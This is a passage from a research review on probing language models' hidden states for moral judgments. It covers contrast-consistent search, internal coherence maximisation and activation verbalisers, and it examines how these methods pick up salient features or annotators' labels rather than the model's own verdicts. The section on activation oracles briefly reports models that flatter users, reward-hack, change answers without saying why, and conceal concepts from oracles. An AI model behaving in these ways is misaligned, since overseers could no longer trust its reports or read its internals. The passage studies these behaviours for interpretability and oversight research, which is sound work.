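| Probe on Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

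Both probes had learned from the same choices by the default assistant, but when the model's preferences changed, the probe on the hidden states reversed its ranking and the one on the text encoder didn't. The hidden-state probe therefore departed from the pattern in its labels, which can't be tested on cases where the model and the labels agree. The encoder can respond to such instructions, though, since its probe did reverse on true and false statements when the prompt said "you must lie".

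Across a wider set of tasks, the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, and the probe still predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That is the right sign, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Gilg and colleagues found the same kind of transfer between versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to have different characters. But when they compared the default assistant with a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist, probes trained on one were essentially useless for predicting the other. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* likewise found that the internal representation of a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona. So the evidence that a probe can track a model's values when they differ from the probe's training labels is strongest for values adopted in a prompt, and mixed for values that training instilled.

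### An experiment with a known moral code

No published study appears to have trained a model to hold known, unusual moral views and then tested a probe trained on ordinary human labels. A study could do this by adapting Mallen and colleagues' design. Suppose the model is trained on a moral code under which wasting food is seriously wrong and lying to strangers is fine, but which otherwise matches ordinary opinion.

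1. Fine-tune a model on essays, advice and decisions that apply the code. Check that it also acts on the code in new settings, for instance by objecting to a banquet plan that throws away the leftovers. A model that has only learned to recite verdicts may fail this check.
2. Train a probe on human labels, using only acts about which the code and the annotators agree. The labels then give the probe no reason to prefer either.
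3. Test it on disputed acts, such as "He scraped half his dinner into the bin" and "She told a tourist that the museum was shut." Use the hidden state at the end of the description, before any question about right and wrong, so that the probe can't pick up an answer the model is about to give.
4. Train another probe on all the human labels, including disputed acts, and test it on new disputed acts.
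5. Repeat everything on the original model, before fine-tuning.

Suppose the test has 200 disputed acts. If the probe trained on agreed acts agrees with the code on 170 of them, and the matching probe on the original model agrees with it on 20, wording can't explain the difference, because both models were given the same sentences. The probe must be using something that the fine-tuning changed. If the probe trained on all the labels agrees with the code on only 40, the usual way of training moral probes has hidden a judgment that the probe trained on agreed acts could detect.

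If the probe's output matched the annotators' labels, the result would be harder to interpret. The probe might be detecting valence, since lying sounds worse than scraping a plate. To check for this, the disputed acts should include some pleasant lies and some disgusting waste. The probe might also be detecting the conventional verdict, which the model could still represent alongside its new one. Or the fine-tuning might have changed the model's behaviour but not its judgments. The behavioural check in the first step can make that less likely but can't rule it out.

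### Readers that answer in words

Some newer methods replace the probe with a second language model, often called a verbaliser, that takes hidden states as input and describes them in words. One could give it the hidden states for "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" and ask whether the model judges the act to be wrong, which requires no moral labels. But the verbaliser can also produce moral verdicts, so it may be able to recover the sentence from the hidden states and give its own verdict instead of the model's.

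Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this with factual questions in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They studied Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a language model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the verbaliser to answer questions about hidden states. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no hidden states. On six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, the control and LIT both averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the control averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as LIT's on most of the six kinds of fact.

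These results show that the questions could be answered without any knowledge from the model under study. To test whether verbalisers could report such knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, and fine-tuned a model until it had learned these facts. Neither Patchscopes nor LIT got a single answer right from that model's hidden states. In a second version, they gave the verbaliser the same knowledge, and Patchscopes averaged 35% over six attributes and LIT 24%. With hidden states from a model that hadn't been trained on these people, the averages were 37% and 27%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were guesses. Still, accuracy did not visibly depend on whether the model under study had learned the facts.

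Activation oracles are a later kind of verbaliser, trained on a wider range of tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles did no better than chance, or barely better, on three tasks where recovering nearby text can't help. One task was to tell whether a model had changed its answer to please the user when its written reasoning never mentioned the user. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting that a model had been steered before the steering showed in its text.

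In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and the way the oracle receives hidden states, and they describe the gains in capability as marginal. An oracle tested in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.849 at detecting five kinds of behaviour, including flattery and reward hacking. That is far above chance, but a comparison with the same oracle working without hidden states is needed to tell how much of the score comes from reading them. An oracle's failure to report a concept can also mislead. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained on the hidden states of a model that conceals a concept can become unable to detect that concept.

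For a moral question, the no-activation control needs two versions. In the first, the researcher gives the verbaliser the text describing the act instead of the hidden states, to see how it answers from its own judgment. In the second, the researcher gives it only the question, in case the question alone suggests an answer. On everyday acts like those in ETHICS, a capable verbaliser will probably match the model under study whether it receives the hidden states or only the text, since both models learned much the same conventions.

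Li and colleagues propose keeping only the questions that the two models answer differently. With the invented food-waste code, that might leave 100 acts on which the verbaliser contradicts the code when given only the text. It might then switch to the code's verdict on 60 of them when given the fine-tuned model's hidden states, but on only 10 when given the original model's hidden states for the same sentences. In that case, the other 50 switches must come from something that the fine-tuning put into the hidden states.

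## Methods that look for moral judgments without human labels

Researchers can also train a probe without human labels. Such a probe can't learn from annotators that imprudence counts as wrong, or that a small discourtesy doesn't. If it still matches their verdicts on most acts, the match must come from the model or from the researchers' choice of data and settings. Training without labels usually relies instead on a requirement that answers fit together. Contrast-consistent search applies this requirement to a probe's outputs for the two possible answers to a question, and internal coherence maximisation applies it to the labels a model gives to a whole dataset.

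### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method is meant to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false and people can't supply the right answers. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. It could also be applied to moral data.

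1. Write each question twice, once with each answer. One version reads "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. Was this wrong? Yes", and the other ends in "No". Call them x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Run both versions through the model and take the hidden state at the last token.
3. Average the hidden states of all the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" versions.
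4. Train a linear probe p, which gives each version a probability of being true, to minimise this loss, averaged over all questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The third step subtracts the averages to remove whatever all the "Yes" versions have in common. This is necessary because the two versions differ in their last word as well as in which one is true. Without this step, a probe could detect the last word, give every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version 0, and reach a loss of zero while classifying every act as wrong.

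The table gives the loss for the question about the dog under five possible outputs.

| Probe's output | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, "wrong" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Consistent, "not wrong" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistent, both answers true | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Inconsistent, both answers false | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
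| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises a probe that gives neither answer a low probability. The second term wouldn't work alone, since a probe could bring it to zero by giving both answers a probability of 0.

After training, the probe's probability that the act was wrong is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.9 in the first row. The second row has the opposite verdict but an equally low loss, so training can't determine which end of the probe's direction means "wrong".

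The penalty for being undecided makes more sense for questions like whether cats are mammals than for moral questions. A model may have no view on whether it was wrong to take the last biscuit, and a probe that accurately reflected this would have a higher loss than one that picked a side at random. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that unsupervised methods were about as confident about political opinions as about solutions to maths problems.

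Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models, all very old now, and ten datasets with tasks such as judging reviews, sorting news by topic and completing stories. None of the datasets tested moral judgment. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy, five models | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 62.8% | 53.2% |
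| Model's answers, with a corrected threshold | 67.2% | 56.0% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% | 61.7% |
| Principal-component variant | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Supervised linear probe | 83.7% | 78.1% |

Contrast-consistent search beat the models' plain answers by 8.4 points, but 4.4 of those points came from moving the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. The supervised probe scored 12.5 points higher than contrast-consistent search. These tasks have settled answers, so most of that lead probably reflects information that the unsupervised method failed to find. A similar lead on moral data would be ambiguous, because it might come from the supervised probe learning the annotators' conventions.

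The method can pick up information that a model's outputs lack. When Burns and colleagues put incorrect answers to unrelated questions in front of each prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may have come more from the added text itself than from its errors. In another test, they placed the answer word in the middle of the text, where the outputs at the last token should reveal little about it. The probe was 93.7% accurate and the outputs were 71.6% accurate. The task in that test was to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, so the method's best result was on valence, the property most likely to be mistaken for wrongness in a moral dataset.

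Burns and colleagues add that the model must be able to evaluate an input and must actually do so while processing it. They say it isn't clear when this happens. This matters for ethics because a model reading about the dog might represent the spoiled meat and the neighbour without assessing whether "Yes" is the right answer, leaving no verdict for the probe to find.

### The principal-component variant

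A simpler method does nearly as well. For each question, the researcher subtracts the adjusted hidden state of the "No" version from that of the "Yes" version. Principal component analysis then finds the direction u along which these differences vary most. Each question's answer depends on whether its difference is positive or negative along u.

This method has no explicit rule about consistency, but the variance contains one. Let a and b be the positions of the two versions along u. Both average zero after the third step above, so the variance of the difference is

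E[(a − b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

The first two terms are large when the versions lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when a and b have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. This variant came within about a point of contrast-consistent search, so most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs and little from the special loss.

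In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) converted scenarios from the utilitarianism subset of ETHICS to vectors with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that represents a whole text as one vector. They used the first principal component, the direction along which the scenarios varied most, to predict which scenario in each pair was more pleasant. The predictions were correct for 73.9% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on all the training labels. The 73.9% was one of the better results from 14 models, five prompt templates and two ways of comparing scenarios.

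The labels in this subset record pleasantness, so the result suggests that pleasantness can be the main way a model's representations of short everyday scenarios differ. This helps a researcher who wants to measure pleasantness, but one looking for moral judgment could easily find the same direction and mistake it for a representation of moral judgment.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It uses the model's predictions and no probe. The model labels a set of claims "True" or "False", and an algorithm searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another and don't contradict each other. The score for a labelled set D is

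U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label when the prompt contains the other claims and their labels. I(D) is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

Their own small example has four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) the reverse. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each applies to all four labels in its row.

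| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

*The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.*

The third labelling scores badly because it treats lying as harmful and cheating as harmless, so no single idea of harm predicts all four labels. The second is the mirror image of the first. A contrast-consistent probe couldn't separate them, but ICM can, because the model already associates the word "True" with claims it finds plausible. The last row has the highest score even though it makes no sense, since "True" is very easy to predict after three other claims marked "True". Wen and colleagues noticed that the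 penalty alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Give eight claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds more probable after reading the claims labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by δ, keep the change with probability e^(−δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.
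5. Repeat, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels.

The fourth step lets the search escape a bad start. At the beginning, the search accepts about 61% of changes that lower the score by 5, but after a thousand steps it accepts only about 2% of them. It typically takes two to four steps per claim.

Llama models without assistant training, when fine-tuned on ICM's labels, were 77.0% accurate at recognising correct maths solutions and 90.9% accurate at recognising true answers to questions that people often get wrong. Fine-tuning on the correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%. Contrast-consistent search reached 67.0% and 63.0%, even though Wen and colleagues reported results from its best layer and the better of its two directions.

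"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also includes a task that ICM should fail, in which the "better" poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model links poetic quality to the sun, whereas a supervised probe could learn to detect mentions of the sun from a few hundred labels. This limit is useful in moral research, because ICM shouldn't be able to discover an annotator's private convention unless the model already represents it.

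Because ICM depends on the model's outputs, it can't find a judgment that the hidden states contain but no prompt brings out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM as one of several methods that look for the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under a pretrained model. A pretrained model has learned to predict human writing, so its most probable set of moral labels may be the set that people would give, in which case ICM has found a human simulator without using human labels.

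### Results on moral benchmarks

Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on moral data with four base models: the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They sampled 2,024 items from Norm Bank and, according to their table of datasets, 1,024 from each of four ETHICS subsets, leaving out virtue. (Their text gives 2,024 for ETHICS as a whole.)

On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had done only slightly better than chance when asked directly. ICM also beat the chat versions of the models, even when their prompts included many labelled examples, and did at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels. On ETHICS, fine-tuning on human labels did better than ICM.

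| ETHICS subset | Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | Llama-3.1-8B, ICM | Mistral-7B, asked directly | Mistral-7B, ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 65% | 86% | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% | 60% | 49% | 60% |

For deontology and justice, Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose from about 58% to 80%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have "latent moral reasoning capacities" and attribute the weak utilitarianism results to the difficulty of weighing outcomes. The prompt may be a simpler explanation. Their example asks "Which statement is more useful?" but then has the model assess whether one statement is more *pleasant* than the other, which is what the labels record. Freire and colleagues did much better on the utilitarianism subset with a single direction, though with a different kind of model.

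The commonsense result is better evidence about the model than the same score from a supervised probe. ICM didn't fit 2,049 parameters to the annotators' verdicts, so the information that separates the acts must have come from the model's own predictions. This counts against the strongest version of the label-fitting worry, that the moral distinction comes entirely from the human labels.

But researchers still use human labels to score the result. An accuracy of 86% means that the model's most coherent labels match the annotators' on 86% of the acts. The other 14% could be failures of the search or acts on which the model's judgment differs from the annotators', and both count as errors.

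The models' training data may also have included the benchmarks, since ETHICS has been public since 2020 and Norm Bank since 2021. The two benchmarks also overlap, so their results aren't independent. Wen and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised their own datasets, and pointed out that the models did little better than chance when asked directly and that the items had a new format. The first point isn't very reassuring, because ICM is meant to bring out information that direct questions miss, which could include memorised labels. Newly written scenarios would be a better check.

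A property that merely correlates with wrongness could produce much the same labels. If a model sorted acts by how unpleasant they sound, each label would be easy to predict from the others, and most would match the annotators'. (In fact, labels based on almost any property can satisfy the consistency rule.)

Alizadeh and colleagues also report fewer signs of social bias, but the method may explain much of this. They used 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as the claim that women have the right to equal pay. Base models made errors on 11.97% of the statements when asked directly, and on 4.1% with ICM. For any one right, the correct label is the same for all 213 groups. ICM rewards labels for being predictable from one another, so it will push a model towards treating the groups alike, whether or not the model has a settled view about their rights.

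### Random labels as a baseline

Putting labelled examples in a prompt improves a base model's answers even when the labels are random. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured how much of ICM's success this effect explains. They used the datasets from the original ICM paper, which cover maths, common misconceptions, the helpfulness of chatbot responses and the gender of blog authors.

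Giving a model examples with random labels was enough to close 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. A second method used the model's own answers as examples for the next round and removed contradictions between rounds. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap without searching for the most coherent labels.

Examples with random labels show a model what the task looks like and which words to answer with, but they can't teach it maths or morality. Since half the examples say "True" and half say "False", they may also reduce a bias towards one of the words. Villuri and colleagues found something similar on logic problems, where four solved examples moved a misplaced threshold almost exactly to the right position.

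Alizadeh and colleagues didn't include a random-label baseline, so the effect of random labels on moral data is unknown. A prompt full of human-labelled examples might, for example, raise Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the commonsense items from 65% to 88%. If random labels closed 53% to 93% of that gap, they would bring accuracy to between 77% and 86%. ICM reached 86%, so in that case its search for coherence would have added between zero and nine points.

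A strong random-label result would show that the model can distinguish most of the acts without learning from human verdicts. But it would also make the model's moral information look less hidden, because the model would need only a few examples of the format to express it. That is very different from a judgment that the model holds but doesn't express.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. Using the published code and settings that its authors had confirmed, the accuracy of the labels on chatbot responses rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They found that the original prompts ended with a space, which makes Llama models predict a number next. Removing the space slightly improved the models' direct answers, so the original comparison had slightly overstated ICM's gains. If Alizadeh and colleagues kept that prompt format, the same applies to their 65%.

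### Where the labels come back

Unsupervised studies often use human labels outside the training loss, most visibly to choose a probe's direction. Contrast-consistent search can't distinguish a probe from one that gives the opposite answers, so Burns and colleagues scored both on the test labels and reported the better score. This inflates a useless probe's score only slightly, to about 52% on 400 balanced items. But the labels are still needed, because without them a researcher has two groups of acts and doesn't know which contains the morally wrong ones.

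Burns and colleagues describe a way to use logic to work out which of the probe's two groups contains the false claims. Suppose the probe puts "Robbing the shop was wrong" in one group and "Thanking the nurse was wrong" in the other. One of these claims must then be true and the other false, so the combined claim "Both were wrong" is false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works only if the model can handle the combined claim, and Burns and colleagues suggest it only as possible in principle.

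Choosing a layer or a prompt by its accuracy gives the labels more influence. Canavan and colleagues report using the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on a labelled maths dataset. With 32 layers, five prompts and two directions, a researcher has 320 probes to choose from. If all were guessing independently on 400 test items, the best would score about 57%, so picking the luckiest probe can't explain a score of 86%. The bigger problem is that different layers may yield different properties. If the method finds valence at layer 10 and something closer to a verdict at layer 20, choosing by accuracy selects whichever agrees better with the annotators, so their labels again influence which property the probe measures.

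Balancing the dataset takes labels too. Burns and colleagues made sure that each answer was correct equally often, and subtracting the averages depends on this balance. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 for a true version and −1 for a false one. If half the acts are wrong, this number averages zero among the "Yes" versions, and the subtraction leaves it unchanged. If 90% of the acts are wrong, the average is 0.8, and the subtraction lowers the true "Yes" versions from 1 to 0.2. If all the acts are wrong, every version ends up at zero, so the number no longer separates true versions from false ones.

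Labels can even enter through the consistency rule. For the dataset of common misconceptions, the ICM experiments required any two answers to a question to have the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong, so the rule forces all four to be labeled true or all four to be labeled false. A model that confidently labels London false then gets Saint Petersburg right without having to judge that answer. The same problem could arise with ETHICS, because many of its scenarios come in near-identical versions with opposite labels. A rule requiring those versions to have different labels would pass information from the annotators to the model.

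The annotators also shaped ETHICS through its agreement rule, so even without its labels, it consists of cases that most people find clear. To keep human verdicts out, researchers would have to write scenarios without filtering them for agreement, choose the layer with the lowest unsupervised loss, and use logic to fix the direction. They would then compare the result with human labels only once, at the end.

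## Why consistency methods find the most salient feature

Removing human labels from training doesn't settle what a probe detects. Contrast-consistent search assumes that few properties besides truth will satisfy its consistency rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it. In their experiments, the method often found whichever property made the largest difference to the hidden states, even when that property was only which irrelevant word came at the end of the prompt.

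### Every yes-or-no property has a perfect probe

Take any property that a question either has or lacks, and let h be 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. For moral questions, h could record whether the scenario mentions an animal. Now define a probe on the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The consistency term of the loss becomes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

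and the confidence term becomes

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's verdict is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h.

A probe that detects animals reaches the lowest possible loss. It classifies both feeding the neighbour's dog expired meat and taking the dog to the vet as wrong, and it classifies robbing a shop as acceptable. A set of 1,000 questions has 2^1000 possible labellings, and each can be produced by a probe with zero loss.

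The second theorem extends this to probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. Any probe can be made to match any labelling, with no change in its loss, by replacing both of its outputs p with 1 − p wherever its verdict differs from the label.

The theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards only outputs near 0, so it penalises the pair 0.9 and 0.8 much more than the pair 0.1 and 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues used a version that rewards outputs near either 0 or 1, which penalises both pairs equally.

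These theorems prove that the probes exist, but not that training will find them. A real probe has to compute its output from a weighted sum of the hidden states, and some properties may not be computable that way. This restriction is weak on small datasets, because each question has two hidden states, so a linear probe on 2,048 numbers has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of about 1,000 questions.

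Which of these labellings the probe learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most prominent feature could be the model's knowledge, but object that nothing in the loss makes this likely.

### How salience lowers the loss

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) defines a salient feature as a direction along which the data have high variance. As in the principal-component variant, when the difference between the two versions of a question has high variance along a direction, a probe that uses that direction tends to give confident and consistent answers, so its loss is low.

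Suppose a property puts one version of each question at +a and the other at −a. A probe that gives this position a weight of 1 outputs σ(a) and σ(−a). These sum to 1, so the consistency term is zero and the loss is σ(−a)². The loss falls as a grows, from 0.072 when a is 1 to 0.002 when a is 3.

A large enough weight would bring the loss close to zero for the weaker property too, but the loss would take longer to get there. When the weights are still near zero, a small change in weight lowers the loss in proportion to a. Farquhar and colleagues trained each probe for 1,000 steps, and in a run of that kind the loss falls faster at first for the property with the larger differences.

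It is less obvious how a probe could detect a word that appears in both versions. If a film review ends in "Banana" whichever answer comes before it, the word ought to cancel out when the two versions are compared. Laurito and colleagues explain this by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. Imagine that one number in the hidden state depends on the answer word and the last word together:

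| Last word | Version answering "positive" | Version answering "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

If half the reviews end in each word, both middle columns average zero, so subtracting the averages before training doesn't remove this number. A probe that uses it gives opposite outputs for the two versions of every review, as the loss requires, and sorts the reviews by their last word. In moral data, any fact about a scenario, such as whether it involves a child, could affect the difference between "Yes" and "No" in the same way.

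### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They trained 50 probes from different starting weights in each setting and compared them with principal component analysis and with k-means, which sorts points into clusters.

In the first experiment, the models read film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and the question was whether each was positive or negative. The team added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy in classifying sentiment. Principal components and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their starting weights, but many identified the added word 100% of the time and others did not.

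The same manipulation had less effect where the intended feature was more prominent. In DBpedia, the task is to identify which of two topics a text is about. The correct choice made the largest difference to Chinchilla's hidden states and the added word made the second largest, and principal components and k-means classified the topics well. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the added words. Both results fit the salience account.

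In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, stated her randomly chosen view of the review, and then asked what the model thought. The unsupervised methods found Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. This happened with Chinchilla after one mention of her view, but with T5-FLAN-XXL it took a more emphatic prompt that repeated the view several times.

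Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer, rather than track Alice's beliefs. A moral probe could likewise detect whether the answer word suits the mood of the story, as "wrong" suits an unpleasant scene.

In the third experiment, examples in the prompt showed Alice sorting DBpedia texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not state her view of each test item. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer for companies and the right one for other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

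Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no probe tracked Alice's view of companies, although the model's own accuracy on questions about them fell from 96% to 39%. The researchers suspect that smaller models represent the bias less prominently. This experiment has the weakest support, even though it is the closest to the moral case, where the competing feature would be somebody's outlook rather than an added phrase.

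### Prompt wording and principal components

In a fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no distracting feature for the probes to detect. They tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a fictional Professor Smith. They argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction.

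Laurito and colleagues found a similar effect with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements.

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Instruction with professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the information was about as easy to extract without the instruction as with it. The instruction therefore seems to have changed how prominent the information was, rather than making the model think harder about each statement.

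Wording can affect moral features in the same way. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga and colleagues counted the sparse-autoencoder features that separate moral phrases from phrases about other norms, such as manners or prudence. In 12 of 14 dictionaries, these outnumbered the features that separate any grouping of the other norms when the prompt ended in "is morally". Without "morally", they did so in only 3. Adding "morally" to the question may therefore change the probe a researcher gets.

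Finally, Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and principal components gave the same answer more often than two independent methods would. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and err independently agree on 68% of questions. They take the higher agreement as a sign that the consistency rule contributes little. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because maximising variance, as principal components does, already favours consistency, and any two methods will agree more than expected if the same questions are hard for both. Still, the agreement suggests that replacing one method with the other won't avoid the problem.

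In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues gave a more than 95% chance that contrast-consistent search won't directly help with AI alignment, and a 70% chance that consistency methods in general won't.

### Professors, politics and overconfidence

"Banana" and "Shed" are artificial distractions. Canavan and colleagues looked for ones that a real dataset might contain. They tested probes and prompting methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B without assistant training. In one task, the model saw a school maths problem from GSM8K with one correct and one incorrect solution. The problem also contained an added cue that favoured one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

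| Cue | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor endorses the answer | More than 10 points for most methods |
| Extra punctuation in one solution | Within 5 points for most methods |
| One solution in the past or future tense | Within 2 points for most methods |

The team suggests that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient cue to the model. This is plausible, but they inferred its salience from the damage and didn't measure it separately.

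A second task used real statements from LIAR, a dataset drawn from a political fact-checking site. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, all the methods followed political leaning. When it was about factual correctness, they still followed political leaning more closely than correctness, except for ensembles built from principal components. On comments from a news site, every method but one produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness. The exception was a method that repeatedly relabels examples in the prompt.

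When a researcher asks "Was this wrong?", the probe may sort the scenarios by a property other than wrongness, such as political leaning. People divide politically over whether it is wrong to cross a picket line or refuse a vaccine, and a probe that sorted such acts into left and right would still give consistent and confident answers.

The third task mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. Canavan and colleagues wanted methods to be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. They measured this on Llama 3.1 70B with

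relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The ratio is 0.5 if the two kinds of score have identical distributions, and approaches 1 if the political scores sit close together near the middle of the maths scores. No unsupervised method reached 0.6, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUC above 0.8.

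The ratio also falls if a method gives all political claims higher or lower scores than the maths claims. Contrast-consistent search did partly separate the two sources, so overconfidence only partly explains its low ratio. The prompting method that relabels examples was a clearer example of overconfidence, because it scored well on maths but had unwarranted confidence about politics.

Many moral questions resemble the political claims more than the maths, so when a consistency method gives a probability of 0.95, we can't tell from that number whether the model had made a judgment or the method forced one.

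### Moral properties that pass the same test

Several other properties divide everyday acts almost as neatly as wrongness does. Each satisfies the consistency rule but classifies some acts differently than wrongness does.

| Property | A case where it comes apart from wrongness |
|---|---|
| Unpleasant wording | The surgeon sawed off the infected leg. |
| Breach of social convention | He wore a clown costume to his uncle's funeral, as his uncle had asked. |
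| Illegality | She broke her promise to visit a dying friend. (legal, but wrong) |
| What a typical speaker would condemn | Any act that the model judges differently from most people |

More rules of logic wouldn't exclude any of these, because logic constrains how claims combine, whatever their predicates mean. One rule might require "Both acts were wrong" to count as true exactly when each act counts as wrong alone. A probe that treats "wrong" as "illegal" could pass, because "Both acts were illegal" follows the same rule.

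*Disambiguating Moral Circuits* suggests that such confusions are likely. Liga and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden states between better and worse acts to get one direction for moral pairs and another for pairs about other norms. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 across the 14 models. A method that finds the moral direction has therefore largely found the direction for other norms, such as prudence and good manners.

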